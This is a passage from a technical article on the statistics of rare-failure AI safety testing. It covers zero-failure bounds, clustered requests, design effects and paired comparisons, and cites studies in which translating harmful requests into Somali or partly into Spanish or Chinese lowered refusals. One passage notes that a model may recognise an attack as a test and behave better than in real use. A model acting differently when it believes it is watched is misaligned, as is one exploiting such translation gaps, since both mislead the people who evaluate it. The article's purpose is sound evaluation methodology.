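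A weakness of Bayesian bounds is that they depend heavily on the prior when there are zero failures. The Jeffreys prior is just as standard as the uniform one, but after 0 failures in 300 it gives a one-sided upper bound of 0.64% instead of 0.99%. Priors based on earlier experience can change the bound much more. In an example from Winkler and colleagues, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-rays and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. With a prior centred on the old agent's known risk of 0.15%, the bound falls to 0.11%.

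Winkler and colleagues argue that using such knowledge is more honest than pretending to have none. Their argument is persuasive for a new drug that closely resembles an old one, but much less so for the invented study. Basing the prior for the tool session on the model's good record in chat would mean assuming that refusals persist, which is what the researchers are trying to find out.

They also have a good argument against using an upper bound as an estimate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the false-positive rate is 3/13,000, the rule-of-three bound, the chance that she had the disorder is 1.8%. With their best estimate of the false-positive rate, 1 in 14,000, it is 5.3%. Using the upper bound, which was meant to be cautious, therefore made the disorder look less likely. Researchers would make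 the same mistake if they used an upper bound on a judge's false-alarm rate to decide whether a flagged response was a real failure.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that pessimism also builds up when several bounds are combined. Suppose a test has ten categories of harm with 30 clean trials each. Each category has an upper bound of 9.5%, so the average of the ten bounds is also 9.5%. But the 300 clean trials taken together give an upper bound of about 1% on the average failure rate.

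Published results don't always include enough information to calculate an interval. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a response that was more harmful than a standard refusal. The exact interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The number could be anywhere from 4 to 20 (0.24% to 1.2%), so nobody outside the company can calculate an interval for the rate per response.

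### Test plans that allow a few failures

A developer may want a simple pass rule, such as requiring a test to show with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below 1%. The smallest test that can show this has 299 trials and allows no failures. But a model with a true failure rate of 0.1%, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of failing at least once and being rejected.

Allowing a few failures makes the test fairer but requires more trials. Collins's general method for allowing *c* failures is to find the smallest number of trials, *n*, for which a model whose failure rate is at the limit has at most a 5% chance of *c* failures or fewer.

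| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% | At 0.5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% | 5% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% | 5% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 99.9% | 57% | 5% |

All four plans give the same protection against a model that fails 1% of the time, but they differ in how often they reject a model whose true rate is lower. If the developer expects a true rate near 0.1%, allowing one failure is probably worth the extra 174 trials, since it cuts the chance of a wrong rejection from 26% to 8%. If the true rate is 0.5%, even the plan with 1,049 trials rejects the model 43% of the time. A failed test therefore means only that the researchers could not show that the failure rate is below 1%, not that it is above 1%.

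Researchers have to choose the number of trials and the number of failures allowed before they see any results. Suppose a team starts with 299 trials, finds one failure, extends the test to 473 because that plan allows one, finds another, and extends it again to 628. Under this procedure, a model with a true failure rate of 1% passes 9% of the time instead of 5%.

The reliability and confidence percentages in such a plan are also easy to mix up. Collins calculates that 29 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that a system works at least 90% of the time. The summary of the same report swaps the percentages, giving 29 trials for 95% reliability with 90% confidence, which takes 45 trials. Running 29 trials without a failure gives only 77% confidence in 95% reliability.

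### What a clean result is worth against a stated alternative

Kaur compares two hypotheses about the model's failure rate, for example 1% and 0.5%, to work out how much a result with no failures should change someone's beliefs, which an upper bound alone does not show. In 300 independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is 4.9% if the rate is 1% and 22.2% if it is 0.5%. The result is 4.5 times as likely under the lower rate, so it multiplies the odds in favour of that rate by 4.5. Someone who considered the two rates equally likely before the test should now give the lower one a probability of 82%.

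In general, with a higher rate *p*ₕ and a lower rate *p*ₗ, the likelihood ratio for a clean result is

Λ = [(1 − *p*ₕ) / (1 − *p*ₗ)]^*n*

and the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of 1/Λ. Kaur calls the largest shift that a single result can produce within a fixed testing budget the evidential ceiling. When the question is whether a model is safe, the result that reaches the ceiling is the clean one, since every failure weakens the case for the lower rate. Setting a target for the shift and solving for *n* gives the number of clean trials needed. Kaur's figures, which a recalculation reproduces exactly, assume that the lower rate is half the higher one:

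| Shift towards the lower rate | 1% against 0.5% | 0.1% against 0.05% | 0.01% against 0.005% | 0.001% against 0.0005% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The shift in odds a developer needs depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be and on what the developer believed before testing. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, release makes sense only when the odds in favour of the lower rate are at least 100 to 1. A developer who starts at even odds needs the test to shift them by the full factor of 100, which takes 915 clean trials in the first column. One who starts at 9 to 1 in favour of the lower rate needs only 478. The second developer's prior confidence in the model replaces nearly half of the testing, and a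 regulator may not share it.

The choice of the two hypotheses matters at least as much. This table keeps the higher rate at 1% and changes only the lower one:

| Lower rate | Shift from 300 clean trials | Clean trials for a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 1.4 | 2,281 |
| 0.5% | 4.5 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 15 | 255 |
| 0% | 20 | 230 |

The same 300 refusals can thus look like almost no evidence or fairly strong evidence, depending on which two failure rates are compared. Comparing a failure rate with half that rate makes sense when a developer claims that new safety training has halved it. It makes less sense when the question is whether the model fails 1% of the time or hardly ever. Researchers who publish a likelihood ratio need to publish both rates with it, and should ideally choose them before the test.

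#### When one failure outweighs a clean result

Kaur also compares a clean result (no failures) with a single failure in 520 trials, the size of AdvBench. If the two hypothesised failure rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3, while one failure shifts them towards the higher rate by a factor of 1.5, so the failure is stronger evidence. As the two rates rise, a clean result becomes stronger evidence, and it equals a failure when the higher rate is about 0.13%. Kaur concludes that above this rate a clean result outweighs a failure.

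This arithmetic is correct but easy to misunderstand. When a 1% failure rate is compared with a 0.5% rate, zero failures in 520 trials shift the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of 13.7. A single failure also shifts them towards the lower rate, by a factor of 6.8, because a model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times in that many trials. Kaur mentions this effect, which occurs when a rate above about 0.27% is compared with half that rate. A single failure favours the higher rate, but shifts the odds less than a clean result would, only when the higher rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%.

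The crossing rate also depends on the hypotheses. Because Kaur's higher rate is always twice the lower one, a single failure can shift the odds towards the higher rate by at most a factor of two. If the hypotheses are 0.1% and 0.001%, one failure in 520 trials shifts the odds towards the higher rate by a factor of about 60, while no failures in 520 trials shifts them towards the lower rate by a factor of 1.7. One confirmed failure disproves the claim that the model never fails.

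#### The rate below which a clean test certifies little

If a developer can afford at most *N* trials, there is a failure rate below which even a clean result can't produce the required shift. For a required factor of *F* and a lower rate that is *r* times the higher one, this rate is approximately

*p*_min ≈ ln *F* / (*N*(1 − *r*))

The threshold is 0.0014%, or about 1 in 72,000, with 100,000 trials, a factor of 2 and *r* = 0.5. Kaur argues that for harms rarer than this, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

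The conclusion is reasonable for very rare harms, but the boundary depends on the assumptions used to calculate it. It moves to about 1 in 130,000 if the lower rate is a tenth of the higher one instead of half, and to about 1 in 14,000 if the lower rate is nine-tenths of the higher one. Requiring a factor of 10 instead of 2 moves it to about 1 in 22,000. The limit of 100,000 trials is also an assumption. Angell and colleagues sampled more than three million responses from each model, although to only 313 requests. Even below the boundary, a test without failures is useful, because 100,000 independent trials would still put an upper bound of 0.003% on the failure rate.

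Kaur suggests that a stricter scoring rule can make a rare harm practical to study. Counting partial help as a failure makes failures more common, so researchers learn more about partial help when they observe no failures. To use that result as stronger evidence about full compliance, they would need to know how often partial help accompanies it.

#### When the trials are not independent

All of these figures assume independent trials. If the requests within each family of the invented study either all fail or all hold, the shift for 1% against 0.5% falls from 4.5 to 1.2, because the 300 clean trials count as only 30. Even with an intraclass correlation of 0.1 (on a scale from 0, where outcomes in a family are unrelated, to 1, where they are identical), the shift falls to about 2.9 under a model that lets the failure rate vary between families. With the same correlation, the chance of seeing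 no failures when the true rate is 1% rises from 5% to 12%.

When an attacker adapts each message to the previous reply, the whole campaign is one trial, but it can be very informative. Kaur replaces the two failure rates in the formula with the chances that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe and a safe model. In an invented example where these are 90% and 10%, one unsuccessful campaign shifts the odds towards the safe model by a factor of 9. Simple requests with failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean trials for the same effect.

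A failed campaign is strong evidence of safety only if campaigns fail much more often against safe models than against unsafe ones. If a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 85% of the time against a safe one, its failure shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of only 1.5, and five independent failures shift them by a factor of 7.6. Researchers therefore have to measure both success rates. To measure the rate for unsafe models, they need a positive control, which is a model known to produce the harmful output when attacked well. Kaur notes that developers often build such models but almost never publish how often their attacks succeed against them. Even a measured rate may be too high for the model under test, which might recognise the attack as a test and behave better than it would in real use. A failed campaign would then be weaker evidence of safety than calculated.

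## Dividing the budget between requests, variants and repeated responses

Suppose the researchers in the invented study can collect 3,000 responses in the tool session instead of 300. They could write 2,700 more requests, or send each of the existing 300 requests ten times. Responses to the same request tend to resemble each other, as do responses to variants of one idea. So 3,000 responses rarely provide as much information as 3,000 independent trials, and some ways of collecting them provide less than 300 independent trials would.

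### Differences between requests and chance within them

We assume for now that the requests are unrelated and that each has its own probability *p* of producing a failure. Chance then affects the measured rate through both the requests the researchers happened to write and the responses the software happened to sample.

A single response counts as 1 if it is a failure and 0 if not, and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *R* responses to the same request divides this by *R*. Let *W* be the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over all requests, and let *B* be the variance of *p* from one request to another. The law of total variance adds the two parts, so the average for one randomly chosen request has variance *B* + *W*/*R*. Averaging over *N* requests divides everything by *N*:

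variance of the measured rate = *B*/*N* + *W*/(*NR*)

The second part shrinks as the total number of responses, *NR*, grows. The first part, *B*/*N*, shrinks only as the number of requests, *N*, grows, because repeating a request gives no information about other requests.

The table assumes a model that never fails on 95% of requests and fails 20% of the time on each of the other 5%. Its average failure rate is 1%, with *B* = 0.0019 and *W* = 0.008. The standard deviation in the table is the typical distance between the measured rate and 1%, in percentage points.

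| Design | Standard deviation | Share of variance that repeats can't reduce | Equivalent independent trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 requests, 1 response each | 0.57 | 19% | 300 |
| 3,000 requests, 1 response each | 0.18 | 19% | 3,000 |
| 300 requests, 10 responses each | 0.30 | 70% | 1,100 |
| 30 requests, 100 responses each | 0.81 | 96% | 150 |
| 300 requests, unlimited responses | 0.25 | 100% | 1,563 |

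Sending 30 requests 100 times each gives a less precise rate than sending 300 requests once each, even though it takes ten times as many responses. With 300 requests, the first ten responses to each request are well worth having, but even an unlimited number after that would only reduce the standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.25.

Repeats help more when the same request sometimes fails and sometimes doesn't. A repeat would be as good as a new request if every request had the same 1% chance of failing (*B* = 0), and useless if 1% of requests always failed and the rest never did (*W* = 0). Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five attempts per problem under each of two prompts. They calculated a ceiling, 1 + *W*/*B*, on the factor by which repeats can reduce the variance. The median ceiling was 1.34,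 so unlimited repeats would make a typical model's confidence interval only 14% narrower. On average, a model either passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. The ceiling is higher in the example above, at 5.2, because even the vulnerable requests usually get a refusal.

This assumes that the researchers want a rate for the wider population of similar requests. If they only want the rate on these 300, the choice of requests adds no error and the variance is *W*/(*NR*). Pooling all the responses as if they were independent gives the wrong interval for both purposes. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the pooled interval was typically about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

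Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against testing at temperature 0 to remove within-request variation, because this can turn variation within questions into variation between them, or bias the result. In the example, every vulnerable request gets a refusal 80% of the time, so a model that always gave its most likely kind of answer would have a measured failure rate of zero.

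### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups:

ρ = *B* / (*B* + *W*)

ρ also equals the correlation between two outcomes from the same group. If ρ is 0, knowing whether one response failed doesn't help predict the next response to the same request, and if ρ is 1, the next outcome is certain to be the same. However many times a request is repeated, its responses provide at most as much information as 1/ρ independent responses, or about 5 in the example, where ρ is 0.19.

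Published counts suggest that ρ can be much higher than that. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a Mistral model was run as an agent 8 or 16 times on each of 20 tasks, such as closing a case with a note. It did damage in 26 of 208 runs, all on three tasks (12 of 16, 10 of 16 and 4 of 16). These counts give a rough estimate of ρ ≈ 0.5, so even unlimited repeats could only halve the variance. The estimate is uncertain because it depends on three tasks, and a task with no damage in 8 runs is still compatible with a damage rate of up to 37%.

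To see how ρ affects precision, consider the sum of *m* outcomes from one group, each with variance *V*. The sum has *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, and each covariance is ρ*V*. Its variance is therefore *mV*[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ], whereas independent outcomes would give *mV*. The ratio of the two is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the design effect to Kish's work on surveys (1965), where people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent responses that would give an equally precise estimate.

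The same formula covers families of requests. The invented study has families of 10. If ρ within a family is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the 300 requests carry about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the confidence interval should be about 38% wider (√1.9 = 1.38). A correlation as small as 0.1 has this much effect because it applies to all 45 pairs of requests in each family.

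Design effects in real data can be larger. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examines how often language models name individual people, has 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. With ρ = 0.258, the design effect is 5.9, so the 2,400 answers give about as much information as 407 independent ones. In reading-comprehension and multilingual maths tests, Miller found that allowing for related questions made standard errors between 1.1 and 3 times as large. These are not safety tests, and it is unclear how closely harmful requests resemble them.

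When families differ in size, the usual shortcut is to set *m* to their average size. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) shows that an average weighted by size is more accurate, since large families contain far more pairs. Fifteen families of 5 and fifteen of 15 have an ordinary average of 10 but a weighted average of 12.5, which raises the design effect from 1.9 to 2.15.

#### Repeats inside families

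When the researchers also repeat each request, two correlations matter. Let ρ₁ be the correlation between responses to the same request and ρ₂ the correlation between responses to different requests in the same family. For *m* requests per family and *R* responses per request,

design effect = 1 + (*R* − 1)ρ₁ + *R*(*m* − 1)ρ₂

With ρ₁ = 0.19 from the example above and ρ₂ = 0.1, the researchers can compare several ways of spending their budget:

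| Families | Requests per family | Responses per request | Total responses | Equivalent independent trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 1 | 300 | 158 |
| 30 | 10 | 10 | 3,000 | 256 |
| 30 | 100 | 1 | 3,000 | 275 |
| 300 | 10 | 1 | 3,000 | 1,579 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

Sending every existing request ten times raises the study's effective sample size from 158 independent trials to 256. Writing 100 variants of each idea instead of 10 is hardly any better. Spreading the same 3,000 responses over ten times as many ideas would give an effective sample size of 1,579. Repeats are less of a disadvantage when comparing two contexts that use the same requests, because some of the variation between requests cancels out.

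#### Why ρ has to describe the failure itself

Estimating ρ from something more common than a failure, such as a harm score from 0 to 10, can be misleading. Noonan shows that scores and threshold events can have very different correlations, because scores that are uncorrelated overall can still tend to be extreme together. In one set of reading questions grouped by paragraph, the estimated correlation of a model's scores was about zero, while the correlation for landing in the top tenth of scores was 0.064.

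The correlation can also change as the event becomes rarer. In a collection of documents, 1,000 rows gave as much information as about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and 621 for the 95th percentile. The effective sample size therefore depends on what is being estimated, and a ρ measured for partial help may be wrong for full compliance. The correlation in this collection was lower at the 95th percentile than at the median, but it will stay high in a dataset whose rare failures come mostly from a few families in which every variant works.

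### Intervals for grouped trials

Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size into the exact binomial formula. With 0 failures, this would give a one-sided 95% upper bound of 1.88% for 158 trials, compared with 0.99% for 300. The formula needs a whole number of independent trials, and the effective sample size is usually not a whole number (here it is 157.9). More importantly, the design effect matches only the variance. An upper bound after no failures depends on the probability of seeing zero failures, and two kinds of grouping with the same variance can give different values for that probability.

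The beta-binomial model describes the grouping directly by giving each family its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution between 0 and 1. The distribution's two parameters set the average rate and ρ. The chance that a family of 10 has no failures is a product of ten factors, and the chance that all 30 families have none is that product to the 30th power. Setting this to 5% and solving for the average rate gives the upper bound.

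| Assumption | Upper bound after 0 failures in 300 |
|---|---|
| Independent requests | 0.99% |
| One family in ten has identical outcomes, the rest are independent (ρ = 0.1) | 1.10% |
| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.1 | 1.42% |
| Exact formula with 158 trials | 1.88% |
| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.3 | 2.29% |
| Identical outcomes within every family (ρ = 1) | 9.5% |

The second and third rows have the same average family size, ρ and design effect, yet their bounds differ. Using 158 trials is too cautious in both cases. The beta-binomial bound is a better choice, but it requires a value for ρ, which researchers can't estimate from a test with no failures. Such a result is equally consistent with independent requests and with families whose requests always pass or fail together. The researchers have to get ρ from another source, and they can publish the bound for several values to show how much it depends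 on ρ.

Another approach is to bootstrap whole families instead of single outcomes, keeping all the responses in each. If the test finds three failures in three different families, the interval runs from 0% to 2.3%. If all three are in one family, it runs from 0% to 3.0%, because some resamples include that family three times. This method requires no value for ρ and no assumption about the shape of the grouping.

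It does need enough families with failures. If a test finds no failures, the interval is 0% to 0%, as with the ordinary bootstrap. With a true rate of 1% and the beta-binomial model at ρ = 0.1, this would happen in 12% of studies, so the nominal 95% interval would contain the true rate at most 88% of the time. Generalised estimating equations, which Kaur suggests as an alternative to the beta-binomial model, have a similar weakness. They estimate uncertainty from the differences between families' results, and there are none when all 30 families are free of failures.

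Confidence intervals can be unreliable when there are few groups, even if the event is common. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, resampled whole repositories (collections of code) in a programming test. The 95% intervals contained the true score 82% of the time with four repositories, 53% with two and never with one. For rare failures, the number of families with at least one failure is probably a better warning sign of this problem than the total number.

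### Whether to aim for the majority answer

Another way to choose the number of repeats is to measure how many responses it takes to label a request reliably. Larsen did this for Llama 3.1 8B, taking the most common of the 20 labels for each request (five seeds at each of four temperatures) as the correct one. A single response matched that label 92.5% of the time, three responses 95.1% and ten responses 97.8%. When compared only with the majority label of the five seeds at the same temperature, a single response matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

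The 92.5% is an average over very different requests. Under the judge used for this calculation, 68% of requests received the same label all 20 times, so a single response was always right for them. To give that average, a single response must have been right only about 77% of the time for the other 32%.

Larsen recommends at least three responses per request for benchmarks and ten or more for deployment decisions. This is good advice for finding out what the model usually does, but the majority label is the wrong measure when the rare response is the dangerous one. Adding responses makes the label more reliable but also makes a rare failure less likely to appear in it. If a request produces a failure 10% of the time, it has a 10% chance of being counted as a failure with one response, 2.8% with a majority vote over three, and 0.9% with a majority vote over five.

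Larsen's own results suggest that a majority label could hide compliance in practice. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, the model complied at least once in 20 responses. The median expected number of tries before the first compliance was two, so in about half of these combinations the model complied in no more than half of its responses. Reporting the number of failures and responses for every request is more useful, because readers can then calculate the average rate, the majority label, ρ and the share of requests with at least one failure.

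Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports that four of 328 prompts led to a harmful response, but not how many of the five responses to each prompt were harmful, so both ρ and the rate per response are unknown. If each of the four prompts led to one harmful response, ρ is about 0, and if all five responses to each were harmful, it is 1. According to Kaur, the card mentions that one of the prompts disrupted the model in about half of its responses, but this barely narrows the range of possible values.

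Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version* reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts but did not mention that there were five responses per prompt, so a reader would naturally assume one response each. Reporting how many prompts had zero, one, two, three, four and five harmful responses would have prevented the confusion.

### Planning from a pilot

Researchers need a rough estimate of ρ to choose the best design, and they usually want to choose it before running the full test. Qiu used school maths problems to check whether a small pilot can provide that estimate. Each problem is a variant of a template, with different names and numbers. The standard deviation of the model's score was 2.7 percentage points when the test had 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when it had 10 variants from each of 10 templates. With only 10 templates, a 10-point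 difference between two models could easily be due to chance.

The pilot, which used templates from 15 other questions, predicted that concentrating the problems on 10 templates would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49. The measured factor was 3.52. Both are medians over 20 splits of the questions, and individual predictions were off by up to 16%. When the pilot had only six questions, the errors ranged from −38% to +20%.

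The design effect alone predicted a factor of only 2.77. Each draw of 100 templates used a large share of a limited pool, so different draws overlapped heavily and the 100-template scores were unusually stable. Researchers who pick requests from an existing benchmark need to correct for this, but those who write new families from an almost endless supply of ideas can use the simple formula.

A pilot also needs to repeat some of its requests. *Brittlebench* (2026) has only one response to each variant of a question, so its estimate of how much the wording matters also includes chance differences between responses. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three responses per problem were enough to separate the effect of wording from chance, at least for programming.

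The main obstacle for safety tests is that failures are rare. A pilot with 15 families of 10 requests and a 1% failure rate would find 1.5 failures on average, and about a third of such pilots would find none if ρ is 0.1. Qiu had similar trouble estimating ρ for the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, a measure closer to the share of requests that ever fail. The estimates ranged from 0.00 to 0.61, and intervals widened using these estimates contained the true score only 76% of the time in the most concentrated design.

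Earlier test results or a model known to fail can provide more failures for estimating ρ, but Qiu cautions that ρ depends on both the model and the test, so the estimate may not apply to a new experiment. Planning for a range of values is safer. The 300 requests in the invented study are equivalent to 207 independent trials if ρ within families is 0.05, 158 if it is 0.1 and 81 if it is 0.3.

Costs also affect the choice, since writing and checking a new harmful request takes work, while another response is nearly free. If a new request costs *c*₁ and a response costs *c*₂, the number of responses per request that gives the most precise rate for a fixed budget is, in Zhou and colleagues' formula,

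*R* = √[(*W*/*B*) × (*c*₁/*c*₂)]

Suppose a new request uses as much of the budget as 20 responses. The best number of responses per request is then between two and three if the ratio of *W* to *B* is about 0.34, as is typical of their programming problems. It is about nine if the ratio is 4.2, as in the earlier example of erratic failures. Precision changes slowly around the best value, so the exact number isn't critical.

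The formula assumes that requests are unrelated, so it can't show whether a new request should belong to an existing family or a new one. In the invented study, with ρ = 0.1 within families, doubling the number of variants per family from 10 to 20 would increase the equivalent number of independent trials from 158 to 207. Doubling the number of families instead would increase it to 316 with the same total number of responses.

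## Comparing two contexts

To show that a model fails more often in a tool session than in chat, researchers have to measure two small rates precisely enough to tell them apart.

### Separate requests in each context

Suppose first that each context gets its own sample of *n* independent trials, with true failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. The variances of the two measured rates add up, so the standard error of the difference (the typical distance between the measured and the true difference) is

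SE = √{[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*}

A one-sided 5% test raises an alarm only if the new context looks worse by more than 1.645 standard errors, which happens by chance 5% of the time when the rates are equal. For 80% power, the true difference has to lie another 0.842 standard errors beyond that threshold. Setting *p*₁ − *p*₂ equal to (1.645 + 0.842) × SE and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 6.18 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

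For rates of 1% and 0.5%, this is 6.18 × 0.014875 / 0.000025, or about 3,700 trials per context.

| Failure rates to tell apart | Trials per context |
|---|---|
| 3% and 1% | 603 |
| 2% and 1% | 1,824 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 3,679 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 37,065 |

With 300 trials per context, failure rates of 1% and 0.5% would produce an average of 3 and 1.5 failures, so the context with the lower rate could easily show more failures by chance. A two-sided test, which also looks for improvements, raises the required number of trials per context from 3,679 to about 4,670. If the requests come in families, researchers also have to multiply the required number by the design effect.

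Many published comparisons are much too small by this standard. Kaplan (2026) calculates in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. One well-known test of fine-tuned models uses only eight questions, and sampling more replies to each doesn't make up for having so few questions.

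### The same requests in both contexts

The invented study sends the same 300 requests to both contexts, so the researchers can compare each request's results across the two. Requests that fail in both contexts, or in neither, give no information about which context is worse. McNemar's test therefore uses only the discordant pairs, the requests that fail in exactly one context. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) uses the test to compare refusals of the same prompts when the model is told it is being tested and when it is told it is in real use.

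If the context makes no difference, a discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin. For *d* discordant pairs, of which the larger number, *k*, go in one direction, the exact two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × [C(*d*, *k*) + C(*d*, *k* + 1) + … + C(*d*, *d*)] / 2^*d*

where C(*d*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* pairs out of *d*, and any result above 1 counts as 1. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the context has no effect. If six requests fail only in the tool session and none only in chat, it is 2/64 = 0.031. With five it is 2/32 = 0.063, so no result with fewer than six discordant pairs can fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. Researchers who commit to a one-sided test beforehand can halve these values, and then five are enough.

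In the example with 3 failures in chat and 9 in the tool session, two requests failed in both contexts, so seven failed only in the tool session and one only in chat. The p-value is 0.070, even though the measured failure rate tripled.

Pairing helps most when many requests fail in both contexts. Suppose ten requests fail in both, and six more fail only in the tool session. With separate samples, 16 failures against 10 would give a p-value of about 0.3. The paired test leaves out the ten shared failures and gives 0.031. If no request fails in both contexts, pairing makes almost no difference to the p-value.

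Some software replaces the exact test with a chi-squared approximation. *evalci*, a Python library for comparing model evaluations (Chandrahas, 2026), uses the exact test below 25 discordant pairs and the approximation above that. Studies of rare failures will usually have fewer than 25, and the choice of test matters with so few pairs. For five discordant pairs, all in the same direction, the chi-squared test without a continuity correction gives a p-value of 0.025, while the exact test gives 0.063.

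Even the exact test assumes that each discordant pair is a separate coin toss. This is reasonable if the six requests come from six families. If all six are variants of the same fraudulent bank email, a single weakness in the model could explain them all, and the p-value of 0.031 is not valid. A simple remedy is to count each family as one toss. When all the discordant pairs go in the same direction, the p-value is 0.031 for six affected families, 0.25 for three and 1 for one.

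### Planning a paired comparison

Miller gives a formula for the number of requests, *N*, that a paired study needs. In the notation used here for repeated responses, it is

*N* = (*z*_α/2 + *z*_β)² × (ω² + *W*₁/*R*₁ + *W*₂/*R*₂) / δ²

The difference to detect is δ. For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, the *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84. For each context, *W* is the average variance within a request and *R* is the number of responses to each request. ω² is the variance across requests of the true difference between the two contexts. It is small when the same requests are risky in both contexts, and pairing then reduces the number of trials needed.

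With one response per request in each context, the middle bracket is *q* − δ², where *q* is the share of discordant pairs. For *q* = 8/300 and a difference of 2 percentage points, as in the example above, the formula gives about 515 requests. Two separate samples would need 765 requests each for the same two-sided test.

Miller's formula relies on a normal approximation, which fails when a study is likely to produce only a few discordant pairs. Suppose the true failure rate is 1% in the tool session and zero in chat. For 300 requests, the formula gives a power of 41%. But McNemar's exact test needs at least six discordant pairs to reach significance, and the study would produce three on average. The actual power is the chance of getting six or more, which is about 8%. The formula is much more accurate for larger studies. For 80% power in this example, it gives 777 requests, while an exact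 calculation gives about 790.

The approximation can also make weak results look convincing. If four requests fail only in the tool session and none fail only in chat, the approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.03 to 2.6 percentage points, which excludes zero even though the exact p-value is 0.125. A pilot with no discordant pairs would give an estimated variance of zero, so the formula would give a required sample size of zero. For rare failures, calculating power directly from the binomial distribution is safer.

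Miller also gives a standard error formula for grouped questions, which adds up the differences within each group before squaring them. If six requests fail only in the tool session and all six are in one family, using this formula raises the standard error from 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points. The measured difference is also 2.0 points, so it is one standard error from zero.

### Two paired studies of language

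Language suits paired designs because researchers can translate a request and keep its meaning. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) gave four open models 100 harmful requests in English and Somali, with one response to each at temperature 0.

| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Refused only in English / only in Somali | Complied in English | Complied in Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
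| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 7 | 93 / 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 5 | 82 / 4 | 17 | 4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 25 | 73 / 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 60 | 40 / 0 | 0 | 10 |

The largest of the four p-values is about two in a trillion, so chance can't explain the loss of refusals. But most of the lost refusals did not turn into harmful help. For three of the models, 71 to 91 of the Somali responses were "unclear", meaning off-topic, incoherent or in the wrong language. If only compliance counts as a failure, Aya-23-8B fails less often in Somali than in English, and Qwen-2.5-7B fails equally often in both.

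Llama and Gemma never complied in English, so each of their Somali compliances is a discordant pair, and the exact p-values are 0.0005 and 0.002 respectively. Only Gemma's result is easy to interpret. Dahir checked all 30 Somali compliances and found nine coherent Somali passages, all from Gemma. The rest included short assertions, code-heavy text and garbled Somali. The other three models gave helpful answers to at most 2% of 50 harmless Somali requests, so their refusals may have disappeared largely because the models can barely write Somali.

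In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) controlled more of what changes along with the language. They split each request into what the user wants ("write a script") and the harmful operation ("exploit vulnerabilities"). They then made two versions of the request, each with one part translated into Chinese or Spanish and the other left in English. They tested four models on 190 harmful requests.

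Gemini 2.5 Flash refused more often when the harmful operation stayed in English. Its discordant pairs split 12 to 2 for Spanish and 13 to 3 for Chinese, a difference of about 5 percentage points in each language. DeepSeek's pairs split 12 to 2 for Spanish but 2 to 3 for Chinese. The three lopsided splits have p-values between 0.013 and 0.021, but none remains below 0.05 after the planned correction for six comparisons. The researchers later added Mistral Small 4, whose pairs split 28 to 2 for Spanish, and that p-value stays well below 0.05 after correction.

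The operation is usually longer than the other part, so translating it also puts more foreign text into the request. The Mistral result shows that it matters which part is translated, but the reason could be the amount of translated text.

### Selecting requests that the model refused once

A failure in the tool session after a refusal in chat looks like a loss of persistence, but the refusal may have been luck.

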